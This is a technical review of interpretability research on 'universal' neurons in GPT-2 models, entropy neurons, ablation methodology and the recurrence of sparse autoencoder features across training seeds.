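The researchers tested high-scoring pairs of neurons and attention heads by experiment. They took the layer 4 neuron with the highest score for head 0 of layer 5 and deleted its contribution from that head's input alone, at a random sample of positions in the second half of the context. Where the neuron had been active, this reduced the head's attention to the first token and made the head's output larger, as predicted. They show five more pairs, including three in which different layer 14 neurons act on the same head in layer 15.

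This establishes the mechanism for a handful of pairs, but not how many of the model's neurons work this way. It also shows a limit of tests based on text. A neuron whose function is to switch off an attention head may activate in contexts that share no topic or word, and would look uninterpretable to someone who read only those contexts.

### The entropy neuron and its opposite

Gurnee and colleagues found the entropy neuron L23.945 (neuron 945 of layer 23, the last layer) among the neurons with the largest weight norms in GPT-2 medium. Its direct effect on the token scores varied less from token to token than that of any other neuron in the model. Since a last-layer neuron can affect only the final prediction, this neuron's large weights seemed to do almost nothing.

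The explanation involves the last steps of the model, where it normalises the final internal state $\mathbf{x}$, turns it into scores, and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\mathbf{p} = \text{softmax}\left(\mathbf{W}_U\,\frac{\mathbf{x}-\bar{x}}{s}\right), \qquad s = \sqrt{\epsilon + \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}(x_k-\bar{x})^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average of the $d$ numbers in the state, and the constant $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. The denominator, $s$, grows with the size of the whole internal state, including any part that the unembedding ignores, so a neuron can shrink everything else by writing a large amount in a direction the unembedding ignores.

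Suppose the state has length 10 after centring, and a neuron adds a component of length 17.3 in an ignored direction at right angles to it. The total length becomes 20, so layer normalisation makes the rest of the state half as large as it would have been, and all the scores halve. If three tokens had scores of 4, 2 and 0, their probabilities change from about 87, 12 and 2 percent to 67, 24 and 9 percent. The tokens stay in the same order, but the prediction is less certain. Entropy, $-\sum p \ln p$, measures this uncertainty and rises from 0.44 to 0.83.

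To test this, the researchers fixed L23.945's activation at a series of values and compared the effects with those of 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Higher activations of L23.945 greatly increased the denominator and the entropy but mostly left the rank of the correct next token unchanged. The loss fell when the model had been too confident and rose when it had not been confident enough.

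The researchers found a second neuron, L22.2882, whose output weights have a cosine of −0.886 with those of L23.945, so the two write in nearly opposite directions. It also has a large weight norm, and raising its activation lowers the denominator and the entropy. This requires the state to already have a large component along their shared line, which L22.2882 then cancels. The same geometry might explain why raising the entropy neuron's activation sometimes lowered the entropy, which the researchers noticed but didn't explain. If the state's component along that line initially points opposite to the neuron's output, adding that output first makes the state shorter.

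GPT-2 small has an even more striking pair. But Gurnee and colleagues cautioned that forcing a neuron to a fixed value doesn't show that the model itself uses the neuron to express uncertainty.

It isn't clear whether either neuron in the medium model is universal by the study's own definition. Gurnee and colleagues list entropy neurons under "universal neurons" in the caption of their opening figure, but they found L23.945 through its weight norm and give no excess correlation for it or for L22.2882. Calculating the best matches would take little memory, because each neuron needs only one row of the correlation matrix per comparison model, or about 1.6 megabytes of running totals for all four models. Until someone calculates these matches and the baselines, there is evidence that the same type of neuron recurs but not that the neurons activate on the same text.

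### How entropy neurons work

Stolfo and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original study, examined the mechanism on ordinary text. They selected six entropy neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 small, which had large output weights and little variation in their effect on token scores. They replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss, once normally and once with the denominator of the final layer normalisation held at its original value. For example, if the loss changes by 0.05 in the first case and by 0.01 in the second, 80 percent of the neuron's effect passes through the denominator. The two measurements hardly differed for 100 random neurons, but the gap was large for the entropy neurons.

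A singular value decomposition of the unembedding matrix shows why the entropy neurons affect token scores so little. It ranks the directions in the internal state by how strongly they influence the scores. In GPT-2 small, training leaves the last dozen or so of the 768 directions with almost no influence, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely into these.

Neurons of this kind exist in all the models that Stolfo and colleagues tested, though their reliance on layer normalisation differs:

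| Models | Share of entropy neurons' effect that passes through layer normalisation |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, LLaMA2 7B, Phi-2 | About 80% |
| Pythia 410M and 1B, Gemma 2B | About 30–40% |

GPT-2 medium also gave broadly consistent results. Dropout may be one cause of the variation. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia-160M that differed only in whether training used dropout, and the unused directions were much more pronounced in the version with it. They expect entropy neurons to be more common in models trained with dropout, which would include the GPT-2 replicas. However, they compared the unembedding matrices and didn't count the entropy neurons in the two versions.

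On ordinary text, the strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 small slightly increases the loss when the model is right and prevents large losses when it is confidently wrong. In one example, the model confidently but wrongly completed the fragment "Mes" as "Mesotherapy", and the neuron's activation reduced the loss.

Repeated text shows the neuron's role most clearly. When a passage occurs twice, the model can predict the second copy with high confidence because attention heads find the earlier occurrence and look up what came next. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small sequences of 100 tokens followed by the same 100 tokens. During the second copy, they limited the neuron's activation to its average during the first. This lowered the entropy by up to 70 percent, so the neuron normally offsets much of the added confidence. When they directed three of the heads to the beginning-of-sequence token,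 which largely switches them off, the neuron's activation dropped close to its level during the first copy. This partly addresses Gurnee and colleagues' caution, because here the model itself activates the neuron in a specific situation.

In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested whether this restraint affects the model's answers. They gave models a false statement followed by the start of the same statement, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". A model can copy "Italy" from the context or answer "France" from what it learned in training. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model Phi-1.5, they replaced the activations of 12 entropy neurons with their averages. Of the prompts the model had originally completed with neither answer, 2.5 percent switched to the copied answer, compared with 0.3 percent when they did the same to random neurons.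 Of the prompts it had answered from memory, only 0.4 percent switched to copying, compared with 0.2 percent for random neurons.

The neurons thus discourage copying, but they rarely determine the answer. In Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B, their effect also differed less from that of random neurons. In Llama-3-8B, the entropy neurons had smaller output weights than the layer's other neurons, so a search for large weights alone would miss them. Tighidet and colleagues therefore did not use weight norm as a criterion, although it had led researchers to L23.945.

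More evidence for the role of layer normalisation comes from GPT-2 models without it. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), researchers replaced the activations of the top three of these neurons with their averages. The loss changed substantially in the original models but hardly at all in the versions without layer normalisation. Those versions are also overconfident, but the neurons' lack of effect doesn't fully explain this. When the three neurons were disabled in both versions of GPT-2 medium, the entropies matched, but the losses still differed by about 0.06, or 2 percent.

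### Why there are so many near duplicates

Many universal neurons seem to do the same thing as others in the same model, including 105 that respond to the beginning-of-sequence token. This surprised Gurnee and colleagues, because one neuron with twice the output weights could replace two copies, freeing the other for something else. They offered five possible explanations.

The first is that weight decay encourages the model to spread a computation over several neurons. Simple arithmetic suggests that this incentive is weak. A neuron whose input and output weights both have length 2 has a penalty of $4 + 4 = 8$. Two copies with the same input weights and half the output weights have a combined penalty of $2 \times (4 + 1) = 10$. Two copies with both sets of weights shrunk to length $\sqrt{2}$, and the bias reduced to match, have a combined penalty of 8 and roughly the same effect when strongly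 active. Splitting the neuron lowers the penalty only if its output weights are much larger than its input weights.

The second explanation is dropout, which could encourage backup copies of neurons if it switched off individual neurons at random. These models instead apply dropout to the output of the feed-forward layer, so it would zero the same entries in the contributions of a neuron and its copy.

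Third, the duplicates may be neurons that were useful earlier in training but that the model can no longer easily repurpose. Stanford's checkpoints can be used to test this, because such neurons should have mattered more to the loss in earlier checkpoints than in the final model.

The fourth possibility is that the neurons only look like duplicates. They may respond to the same common feature but to different rare ones, as with the pair that both responded to commas and still had a correlation of 0.91.

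The fifth is that the neurons form an ensemble, in which each detects the same feature with its own random error. Averaging four such neurons would halve the typical error if the errors were independent.

To narrow down these explanations, Gurnee and colleagues found each neuron's most similar neighbour in the same model by input weights and by output weights. Universal neurons have much closer neighbours than other neurons do, but very few are literal copies. The researchers take this as support for the last two explanations, and note that duplication may be a fairly small effect overall. One could distinguish the two by removing the shared feature's tokens from the text and examining which remaining tokens still activate each neuron strongly. These should form recognisable groups, different for each neuron, if the fourth explanation is right, and look like noise if the fifth is.

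The beginning-of-sequence neurons don't fit the ensemble explanation well. No text comes before the first token, so each neuron in a trained model has the same activation on it every time, and there is no random error to average out. The study also excluded that token from its correlations, so if all 105 neurons passed the threshold, they did so because of how they activate on other text. They are labeled by the token on which they are most active, which doesn't explain what they have in common with their counterparts on other tokens.

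## When universal neurons form and what removing them does

The near duplicates may exist because they were useful earlier in training and the model could no longer easily repurpose them. Testing this requires knowing when universal neurons form and how much a model depends on them. Nandan and colleagues studied both in Stanford's GPT-2 small models, using checkpoints from steps 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 of the 400,000 training steps.

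### Growth during training

With a cut-off of 0.5, the share of universal neurons grew from 4.74 to 5.71 percent, or from about 1,750 neurons at the first checkpoint to 2,050 at the second and 2,100 at the third. The count rose by about 300 over the first interval and by only 55 over the second. The increase had nearly stopped by 300,000 steps, although Nandan and colleagues describe it as steady.

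The share of neurons that were universal at the first checkpoint measured, a quarter of the way through training, was already 83 percent of the share at the third, so most universal neurons formed in that first quarter. Measuring Stanford's earlier checkpoints could show when the first neurons become universal.

Nandan and colleagues also write that the increase is most notable in deeper layers. They break down persistence by layer but not the number of universal neurons, so readers can't check this.

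### Persistence between checkpoints

Persistence is the chance that a neuron that is universal at one checkpoint, $t_1$, is still universal at a later one, $t_2$:

$$P_{\text{persist}} = P(\text{universal at } t_2 \mid \text{universal at } t_1)$$

More than 80 percent of universal neurons were still universal at later checkpoints, compared with the roughly 5 or 6 percent expected if the checkpoints were unrelated. Persistence was above 90 percent in the last two layers, 10 and 11, and lowest in layers 2 to 5. It was slightly lower from 100,000 to 300,000 steps than over either shorter interval, which Nandan and colleagues attribute to gradual drift.

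Neurons may persist more at both ends of the network because the vocabulary stays fixed throughout training. Single-token neurons are mostly in layers 0 and 1, and the universal neurons in late layers mostly raise or lower the scores of particular tokens. Neurons in between work with internal representations that the model can still rearrange. Nobody has tested this explanation.

The net increase in universal neurons can be smaller than the turnover. If exactly 80 percent of the 1,750 universal neurons at the first checkpoint were still universal at the second, 350 would have dropped out, and 650 of the 2,050 at the second checkpoint would be new. If 90 percent were still universal, 175 would have dropped out and about 475 would be new.

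Some of this turnover probably comes from small fluctuations around the cut-off. The share of universal neurons roughly halves each time the cut-off rises by 0.1, so many neurons lie just above the cut-off of 0.5. If each neuron's excess correlation shifted by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05 between checkpoints, about 11 percent of universal neurons would fall below the cut-off without any change in their function. A persistence of 85 or 90 percent is therefore compatible with a very stable set of neurons.

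Persistence can also overstate how stable a neuron is. A neuron in model a could match a comma detector in model b at 100,000 steps and a neuron with a different function at 300,000 steps, and it would still count as persistent. Correlating a neuron's activations on the same text at two checkpoints would measure stability more directly. Doing this for non-universal neurons as well would show whether universal neurons are unusually stable or whether most neurons barely change after the first quarter of training.

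### How the models' predictions converge

Models trained from different seeds can make similar predictions as well as share universal neurons. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) tracked how closely such models' predictions agreed during training. They compared the predictions of PolyPythias models on 4,662 tokens from the Pile, using five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters and five seeds per size.

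Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two models' probabilities for the next token. If one model assigns probability $P(x)$ to token $x$ and the other assigns $Q(x)$, the divergence is

$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

It is 0 if the two models agree exactly and grows as they differ. With three possible tokens, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 in one model and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the other give a divergence of about 0.085. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged the divergence over pairs of seeds and over tokens, and found four phases:

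| Phase | Training steps | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Up to about 16 | The models give all tokens nearly equal probabilities |
| Sharp convergence | About 16 to 256 | The models learn how common each token is, and their predictions become much more alike |
| Sharp divergence | About 256 to 2,000 | The models begin to use context, each in its own way, and their predictions move apart |
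| Slow reconvergence | From about 2,000 | Predictions slowly become more alike again, faster in larger models |

The average prediction loss fell throughout, so during the third phase the models moved away from each other while each got better at predicting real text. In the last phase, the smallest models barely reconverged and ended about as far apart as they had started. This phase began at about the time the models got better at using earlier parts of the text, a sign that they had formed induction heads, the attention heads that let a model predict repeated text. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that these heads may also stabilise training, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

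The four phases also appeared when the models had to choose between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A set of BERT models, which predict missing words instead of the next one, showed the last two phases. Their earliest checkpoint after the start came at 20,000 steps, too late to show the first two. The researchers caution that the learning rate was still rising during the early steps and may have affected the timing.

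If the GPT-2 replicas follow a similar course, all three of Nandan and colleagues' checkpoints fall in the slow final phase. The first is at about 50 times the step where Pythia's sharp divergence ends, although step numbers are only roughly comparable between the two families. The slow growth in universal neurons fits with slowly reconverging predictions, but comparing the two in the first few thousand steps would be more informative. Universal neurons might appear while the models are learning token frequencies, or only once the models have begun to use context in similar ways. Counting them at Stanford's early checkpoints and measuring the divergence between seeds at the same steps would distinguish these possibilities.

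The models' predictions also converged more reliably on common tokens and function words, such as determiners and prepositions, than on rare tokens and content words. On rare tokens, their predictions ended further apart than before training. This pattern could be related to the many universal neurons that respond to common words and punctuation, since a feature that is useful on many tokens helps every run. But neither group tested the connection, and a model can predict a common word reliably without dedicating a neuron to it.

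Larger Pythia models make more similar predictions across seeds, but the share of neurons that match across seeds seems to fall with model size. PolyPythias could be used to test whether both trends hold within one family of models, because the same models would provide both measurements.

### Removing universal neurons

Correlations can't show whether a model uses a neuron. Researchers commonly test a component's importance by ablation, which means removing it and comparing the model's performance with and without it (Li and Janson, 2024, *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*). Nandan and colleagues used zero ablation, which sets a neuron's output to zero. At each checkpoint, they ablated the universal neurons and, separately, the non-universal ones, and measured the effect in two ways.

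The first was the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after the removal, the same quantity that Fehlauer and colleagues computed between seeds. The second was the increase in loss. In the example above, if the original model's probabilities were exactly right, the average increase in loss from switching to the second set of probabilities would equal the divergence, 0.085. But a model's probabilities are never exactly right, so a removal can change many predictions without making them worse on average, which produces a large divergence and a small increase in loss.

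Removing the universal neurons shifted the predictions substantially and raised the loss in every model at every checkpoint. Removing non-universal neurons had little effect. Nandan and colleagues concluded that universal neurons are "core components of the model's learned algorithm". They report the sizes of these effects only in graphs, so the result is best treated as a ranking of the two groups by effect. The ranking was the same with cut-offs of 0.4 and 0.6.

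They also removed universal neurons from one layer at a time. Removing those in the first layer had by far the largest effect on both measures, which they interpret as a sign that these neurons encode critical low-level information. This is plausible, because many neurons in that layer extend the model's representation of the current token. But the first layer also feeds into the other 11, so an error introduced there can distort their computation, while removing neurons from the last layer can affect only the final prediction.

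### The problem with the control

Taken literally, the result for non-universal neurons means that zeroing all of them barely changed the model's predictions, which is hard to believe. At the last checkpoint, about 34,760 of the 36,864 neurons were not universal, and their weights and biases make up about 53 million of GPT-2 small's 124 million parameters. If so, more than 40 percent of the model would be nearly useless.

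Zero-ablating non-universal neurons should also be especially harmful. Universal neurons are close to zero on most tokens, so zeroing them makes little difference there. Many non-universal neurons are active often, and zeroing one removes a contribution that later layers receive on almost every token. The rest of the network might repair some of this damage. *The Hydra Effect* found that when one layer of attention heads was removed, a later layer seemed to take over its function. But the attention heads and the few universal neurons seem unlikely to make up for the loss of about 94 percent of all neurons.

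The small effect of removing non-universal neurons would be unsurprising if Nandan and colleagues had removed only a random sample as large as the universal group. That sample would be just 6 percent of the non-universal neurons. Their method section refers to "control (non-universal) neurons", which could mean a sample, but their results describe removing "all non-universal neurons", and they describe the layer-by-layer experiment similarly. The paper, as released in July 2025, doesn't mention matching the groups by size, layer or weight norm, so it is unclear from the text which neurons they removed. Anyone repeating the experiment should first count the zeroed neurons in each condition.

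A random sample of equal size would still be a weak control, because its neurons would be spread differently over the layers. Suppose removing 100 neurons from the first layer raises the loss by 0.10 and removing 100 from any other layer raises it by 0.01, whether or not they are universal. Removing 1,200 universal neurons, 400 of them in the first layer, would raise the loss by 0.48. Removing 1,200 random neurons, spread evenly over the 12 layers, would raise it by 0.21. The universal neurons would look more than twice as important, although universality made no difference. The layer-by-layer experiment avoids this problem but not the differences in group size and weight norm.

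### What a sound test needs

The universal and control groups should have the same number of neurons in each layer and similar weight norms. A large norm is a sign that the model relies on a neuron, so this comparison tests whether universal neurons matter more than their norms would predict. A second control group, matched only by layer, would test whether they matter more than the average neuron in the same layers. Both comparisons are useful and could easily give different results.

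The experiment should also include mean ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation with its average over a large sample of text. For example, one neuron might be at 5 on 1 percent of tokens and at 0 on the rest, while another varies between 2.5 and 3.5 on all tokens, with an average of 3. The first neuron's average is only 0.05, so zeroing it and mean ablation give nearly the same result. Zeroing the second lowers its activation by about 3 on every token, while mean ablation changes it by at most 0.5. Most of the harm from zeroing the second neuron would come from losing a constant, which carries no information about the text.

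Removing many neurons also changes the denominator in the final layer normalisation. Repeating the measurement with the denominator fixed at its original value, as Stolfo and colleagues did for entropy neurons, would separate a general change in the model's confidence from the loss of specific information. This check matters for a control group matched by norm, because that group could include entropy neurons by chance.

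Averaging the loss over all tokens can conceal what a neuron does. Suppose removing one neuron raises the loss by 0.5 on the 0.1 percent of tokens where it is active, and removing another raises it by 0.001 on half of all tokens. Both removals raise the average loss by 0.0005, but the first neuron is essential to a narrow task, while the second helps slightly on many tokens. Measuring the loss separately on tokens where the neuron is active and tokens where it is inactive distinguishes the two cases.

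Attention heads can carry a neuron's effect to later tokens, so this split should also have a separate category for tokens before the neuron's first activation in a context. Removing the neuron can hardly affect those tokens, since GeLU keeps inactive neurons close to zero. A substantial change in their loss would suggest a bug or an effect of the ablation value itself.

Removing neurons one at a time can also underestimate the combined effect of duplicates. Suppose the correct token's score is 4 points higher than that of its only competitor, and two duplicate neurons contribute 2 points each. The loss is then 0.018. Removing one duplicate raises it to 0.127, and removing both raises it to 0.693. Removing both together therefore increases the loss about three times as much as the two single removals combined. Self-repair of the kind described in *The Hydra Effect* could hide even more of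 the pair's effect.

Duplicates also affect group comparisons. Removing all universal neurons removes whole sets of duplicates, while removing a random control group usually removes only part of any set. Some of the difference between the groups would then come from whether whole sets were removed.

### A design for GPT-2 small

The following experiment would meet these requirements with modest resources. It uses the finished version of model a, in which about 1,530 neurons are universal by Gurnee and colleagues' definition.

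1. Compute each neuron's average activation on one sample of text, and keep a separate sample of 1 million tokens for the measurements.
2. For each universal neuron, list the neurons in the same layer that have a weight norm within 10 percent of its own and an excess correlation below 0.3. Neurons between 0.3 and 0.5 would blur the comparison, because they are nearly universal.
3. Draw one control for each universal neuron at random, without using any neuron twice. Repeat this to get 20 control groups.
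4. Drop universal neurons that have no suitable control, and report how many there were.
5. Run the model unchanged, then with the universal group removed by zero and by mean ablation, then with each control group removed in both ways.
6. Sort the universal neurons into sets of duplicates, for example by linking neurons whose activations correlate above 0.8 within model a. Remove each set as a whole, and compare the result with the sum of its single removals and with an equally large set of controls.

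Steps 2 to 4 are the most likely to cause trouble. An average layer has about 128 universal neurons, and the tenth of the layer with the largest weight norms contains only 307 neurons. If most universal neurons are in that tenth, about 180 others remain as controls, so the 20 control groups will overlap heavily. The experimenter may then have to allow a wider range of norms or use smaller groups.

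Step 5 takes 43 runs over 1 million tokens, which is less than half of the text that Gurnee and colleagues ran through each model to compute their correlations. The results might look like these invented figures for the KL divergence:

| | Universal neurons | Control groups (lowest to highest) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0.30 | 0.35–0.45 |
| Mean ablation | 0.28 | 0.08–0.12 |

With zero ablation alone, the experimenter would conclude that universal neurons matter less than their controls. Mean ablation reverses this, because much of the damage to the control groups came from removing the constant part of their activations. The universal neurons would then carry more information that the model uses than other neurons with similar norms in the same layers. If 0.28 fell within the range for the control groups, there would be no evidence that universality predicts importance beyond layer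 and weight norm.

The divergence between models trained from different seeds provides a scale for judging whether 0.28 is large. In Fehlauer and colleagues' comparison of Pythia models, tokens in the middle of the ranking had a divergence of about 0.41, and the extremes they list were about 0.01 and 2.9. Measuring the same divergence for GPT-2 small would require running models a and b only once each on the same text. Calling the effect substantial would be justified if removing the universal neurons changed model a's predictions more than replacing model a with model b would.

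Also removing the sets of duplicates from step 6 at earlier checkpoints would test whether some of them are left over from earlier in training. Nandan and colleagues ran their ablations at three checkpoints but did not follow particular sets of neurons from one to the next.

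## Using universality to find interpretable neurons

If universal neurons are usually interpretable, researchers can use universality as a filter and study only the neurons that have close counterparts in a second model trained from a different seed. They wouldn't need to decide in advance which features to look for. In the journal version, Gurnee and colleagues call this "an effective unsupervised approach to identify interpretable model components".

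### Two arguments for the filter

The appendix of the journal version gives two arguments for expecting universal neurons to be monosemantic.

The first is about importance. In 2022, Nelson Elhage and colleagues trained small artificial networks and chose how much each feature affected the loss. The most important features got their own neurons, and the others shared neurons. The same features should be important in models trained on the same text, so the neurons dedicated to those features should be monosemantic and universal.

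This argument shows only that monosemantic neurons for important features should recur. The filter relies on the converse, that neurons which recur are monosemantic. That also requires polysemantic neurons to recur rarely, which is the subject of the second argument.

Suppose a model can represent 10,000 features, all equally likely to end up on any neuron. If every neuron represents one random feature, a neuron in one GPT-2 medium model will represent the same feature as about 10 of the 98,304 neurons in another. If every neuron represents two features, there are about 50 million possible pairs, so the expected number of neurons with the same pair is about 0.002. With three features per neuron, the expected number of exact matches is about 0.0000006. A polysemantic neuron is therefore very unlikely to have an exact match by chance.

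The figure of 10 is generous, because most neurons are probably not monosemantic. Suppose instead that 1 percent of the neurons in every model (983) represent one feature and the other 97,321 represent two. The number of neurons in model a that match by chance then depends on how many other models must contain a match:

| Other models that must contain a match | One-feature neurons that match | Two-feature neurons that match |
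|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | 189 |
| 2 | 8.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.08 | Almost 0 |

With one comparison model, two thirds of the chance matches are polysemantic, because polysemantic neurons are much more common. Adding a second comparison model removes nearly all the chance matches. Averaging over four, as Gurnee et al. did, protects against them even better.

The table also shows that chance can't explain the 1,253 universal neurons in GPT-2 medium. Something common to all the training runs must make these neurons recur, plausibly the importance of certain features. But a cause that leads every run to the same single feature might also lead them all to the same combination of features.

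### Where the assumptions fail

The second argument assumes all features are equally likely to end up on a neuron, while the first assumes some matter much more than others. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 features fill half of the places on neurons. A neuron that combines two of these popular features would have about 5 exact matches in each of the other models instead of 0.002, and a quarter of all two-feature neurons would combine two popular features. Such pairs will be less common if the most important features mostly get neurons to themselves, but nobody has measured how common they are in GPT-2.

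Features may not combine at random either. Sharing a neuron does the least harm if the two features never occur together, and which features occur together depends on the training text, which is the same for every run. If each feature could share a neuron with only 100 others, there would be 500,000 possible pairs, and a two-feature neuron would have on average about 0.2 chance matches in each other model. That is 100 times more than if features paired at random, but a neuron would still rarely have a match in all four of them.

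Two neurons can pass the threshold without matching exactly. If they share two of three equally strong features, they correlate at about 0.67, which is enough when the rotated baseline is below 0.17. Under the original assumptions, the expected number of such partial matches is about 0.018 per model. This is far higher than the expected number of exact matches but still small, so the argument holds up well against this objection.

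This method does much worse if one feature dominates a neuron. Suppose a neuron activates at 6 on one feature, which is present on 0.5 percent of tokens, and at 2 on an unrelated feature, present on 1 percent. Another model has a neuron with the same first feature but a different second one, equally weak and common. The two neurons correlate at about 0.82, although two thirds of the tokens that activate each one don't activate the other. Only the dominant feature has to match, so there are about 10 chance matches per model, as many as for a one-feature neuron.

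The filter selects neurons whose variance comes mostly from one feature that other models also represent. Such a neuron may have a clear interpretation at its strongest activations but respond to several other things at weaker ones.

### How often universal neurons are interpretable

The precision of the filter is the share of universal neurons that are interpretable. Gurnee and colleagues write in the abstract that universal neurons "usually have clear interpretations", but they give no rate in the journal version. They inspected neurons that had already passed the threshold, and they didn't report a blind comparison of the interpretability of these neurons and the rest.

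Without a comparison to non-universal neurons, it is hard to know how much of the neurons' apparent clarity is due to universality. Someone who expects a pattern may find one in the top examples of many neurons. The study's examples, particularly the neuron that activates after a comma, are convincing evidence that some universal neurons are interpretable, but they don't show how many are.

Later work has scored the interpretability of neurons directly, usually by having one language model write an explanation and another use it to predict the neuron's activations on new text. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) traces this approach to Bills and colleagues at OpenAI, who used GPT-4 in 2023. Of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, they found about 1,000 (about 0.3 percent) with explanations that scored 0.8 or higher. This low rate depends on how good the explanations were, since a neuron with a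 clear function scores badly if GPT-4 fails to describe it.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, compared 100 random neurons with 100 random features from a sparse autoencoder. The features scored significantly higher on average. The researchers also examined a random sample of 50 neurons and 50 features, and found that the neurons typically activated in several unrelated contexts. In *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025), highly activated neurons scored below 0.4 on an interpretability measure, while highly activated autoencoder features scored about 0.7.

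*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares an ordinary dense network with one that forces most of its neurons to be inactive. It tests how accurately a language model can classify examples from an explanation of a neuron, where random guessing scores 0.5. A sample of 100 neurons from the sparse network averaged 0.866, which the paper reports as a 43 percent improvement over a dense network with a similar loss. This implies that the dense network's neurons averaged about 0.61, not much better than guessing.

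These results suggest that a random neuron is usually hard to interpret, so filtering for universality could help. But they concern random or highly activated neurons, not universal ones, and they come from different models and scales, so we can't get a single base rate for GPT-2 medium from them.

Even a high score doesn't establish that a neuron is monosemantic. *DUNE* (2026) describes three neurons in a small Gemma model with scores of 0.64, 0.79 and 0.93, and the one scoring 0.93 responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that autoencoder features from randomised models scored almost as well as features from trained ones, so a score means little without a comparison group.

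### How many interpretable neurons the filter misses

The recall of the filter is the share of all interpretable neurons that are universal. It depends mainly on how many of the other 97,051 neurons in GPT-2 medium are interpretable. If 80 percent of the universal neurons are, the filter finds about 1,000, and recall varies as follows:

| Share of other neurons that are interpretable | Interpretable neurons missed | Recall | Other neurons to inspect per interpretable one |
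|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33% | 320 | 76% | 300 |
| 1% | 970 | 51% | 100 |
| 10% | 9,705 | 9% | 10 |
| 30% | 29,115 | 3% | 3 |

The first row uses the rate from GPT-2 XL, which may be too low for a smaller model because good explanations seem to be rarer in larger models. If a tenth of the other neurons are interpretable, the filter misses more than 90 percent of all interpretable neurons.

In every row, the filter helps researchers find examples quickly, because they have to inspect only 1.25 universal neurons on average to find an interpretable one. But it can't support claims about what the whole model represents unless most interpretable neurons are universal.

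The first argument also predicts low recall. If only the most important features recur reliably across models, a neuron for a minor but clear feature, such as chemical names, may exist in one model but not in another. Researchers looking for rare features, including harmful ones, would have the most reason to look beyond universal neurons.

### Autoencoder features across seeds

Gurnee and colleagues suggest, as future work, repeating their experiments on a larger set of learned features instead of neurons. In a related test, researchers can train several sparse autoencoders on the same model with different seeds, check which features recur, and score the interpretability of both the recurring and non-recurring features.

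In a blog post, EleutherAI compared two autoencoders with 32,768 features each, trained on the sixth feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M. Both were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their starting weights differed. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it activates, and a decoder vector, which it contributes to the reconstruction. EleutherAI paired the features of the two autoencoders one to one and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was above 0.7 for both their encoder vectors and their decoder vectors. Only about 53 percent of features were shared. When a third autoencoder was added, the share of the first one's features with no match in any other fell from 47 to 35 percent.

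The related paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), reports that 42 percent of features were shared, which is lower than the blog post's figure for the same kind of comparison, and doesn't explain the difference. Across nine autoencoders, about 35 percent of features still appeared in only one. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per autoencoder, 30 percent were shared. Older autoencoders, which penalise large activations, shared more features across seeds than those that keep a fixed number of features active on each token.

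Paulo and Belrose then scored the explanations on 100 sequences where a feature was active and 100 where it wasn't. The average score was 0.72. Features found in more of the autoencoders scored higher on average, as the argument for the filter implies. But a significant fraction of the features found in only one autoencoder also scored high. One of these activated on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases and scored 0.865. Another activated on definite articles and similar words in legal language and scored 0.91. Its closest counterpart in the second autoencoder activated on punctuation and short connecting words and scored 0.46.

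*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) measured recurrence more finely with 96 autoencoders trained on layer 7 of GPT-2. It called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 percent. In the main setting, 52 percent of features were stable and 10 percent were unstable. Perfect interpretability scores were 4.5 times as common among stable features.

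That ratio favours the filter, but a perfect score required classifying only 14 passages correctly. According to the paper, just two of these were random, and the rest were chosen for their activations. An evaluator that always answered "active" could therefore get about 12 of 14 right. In a more practical test, Gerasimov and colleagues built a new autoencoder from the features most likely to recur and trained it briefly. Its average interpretability score was 0.850, slightly higher than the 0.818 for a standard autoencoder.

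They also showed how a real feature can fail to recur. They generated artificial activations from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a shared two-dimensional plane. Autoencoders trained from different seeds found the other 80 almost every time. The autoencoders also reliably found the plane, but each run divided it differently, so an individual feature within it reappeared only about a quarter of the time. These features were real, and they failed to match only because several divisions of the plane were about equally good.

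### What carries over to neurons

The autoencoder results suggest that neurons that recur across runs are likely to be easier to interpret on average, but that failure to recur is only weak evidence that a neuron is uninterpretable. Any method with several nearly equal solutions can find a meaningful unit in one run and miss it in the next.

The 53 percent of shared autoencoder features and the 1 to 5 percent of universal neurons measure different things, so one can't be used to estimate the other. The autoencoder studies kept the language model fixed and changed only the tool for analysing it. Gurnee's group changed the language model itself, so the features could be different as well as divided differently. The group also had to match by correlating activations, because two separately trained GPT-2 models have no common space. Two autoencoders for the same model have vectors in the same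 space, so researchers can compare their weights directly.

We also can't assume that recall is equally low for neurons. Autoencoder training favors rarely active features, and explanations of those features scored 0.72 on average, so a filter could miss many interpretable ones. If explanations of ordinary neurons score close to guessing, as in the dense network above, there may be fewer interpretable neurons outside the universal group.

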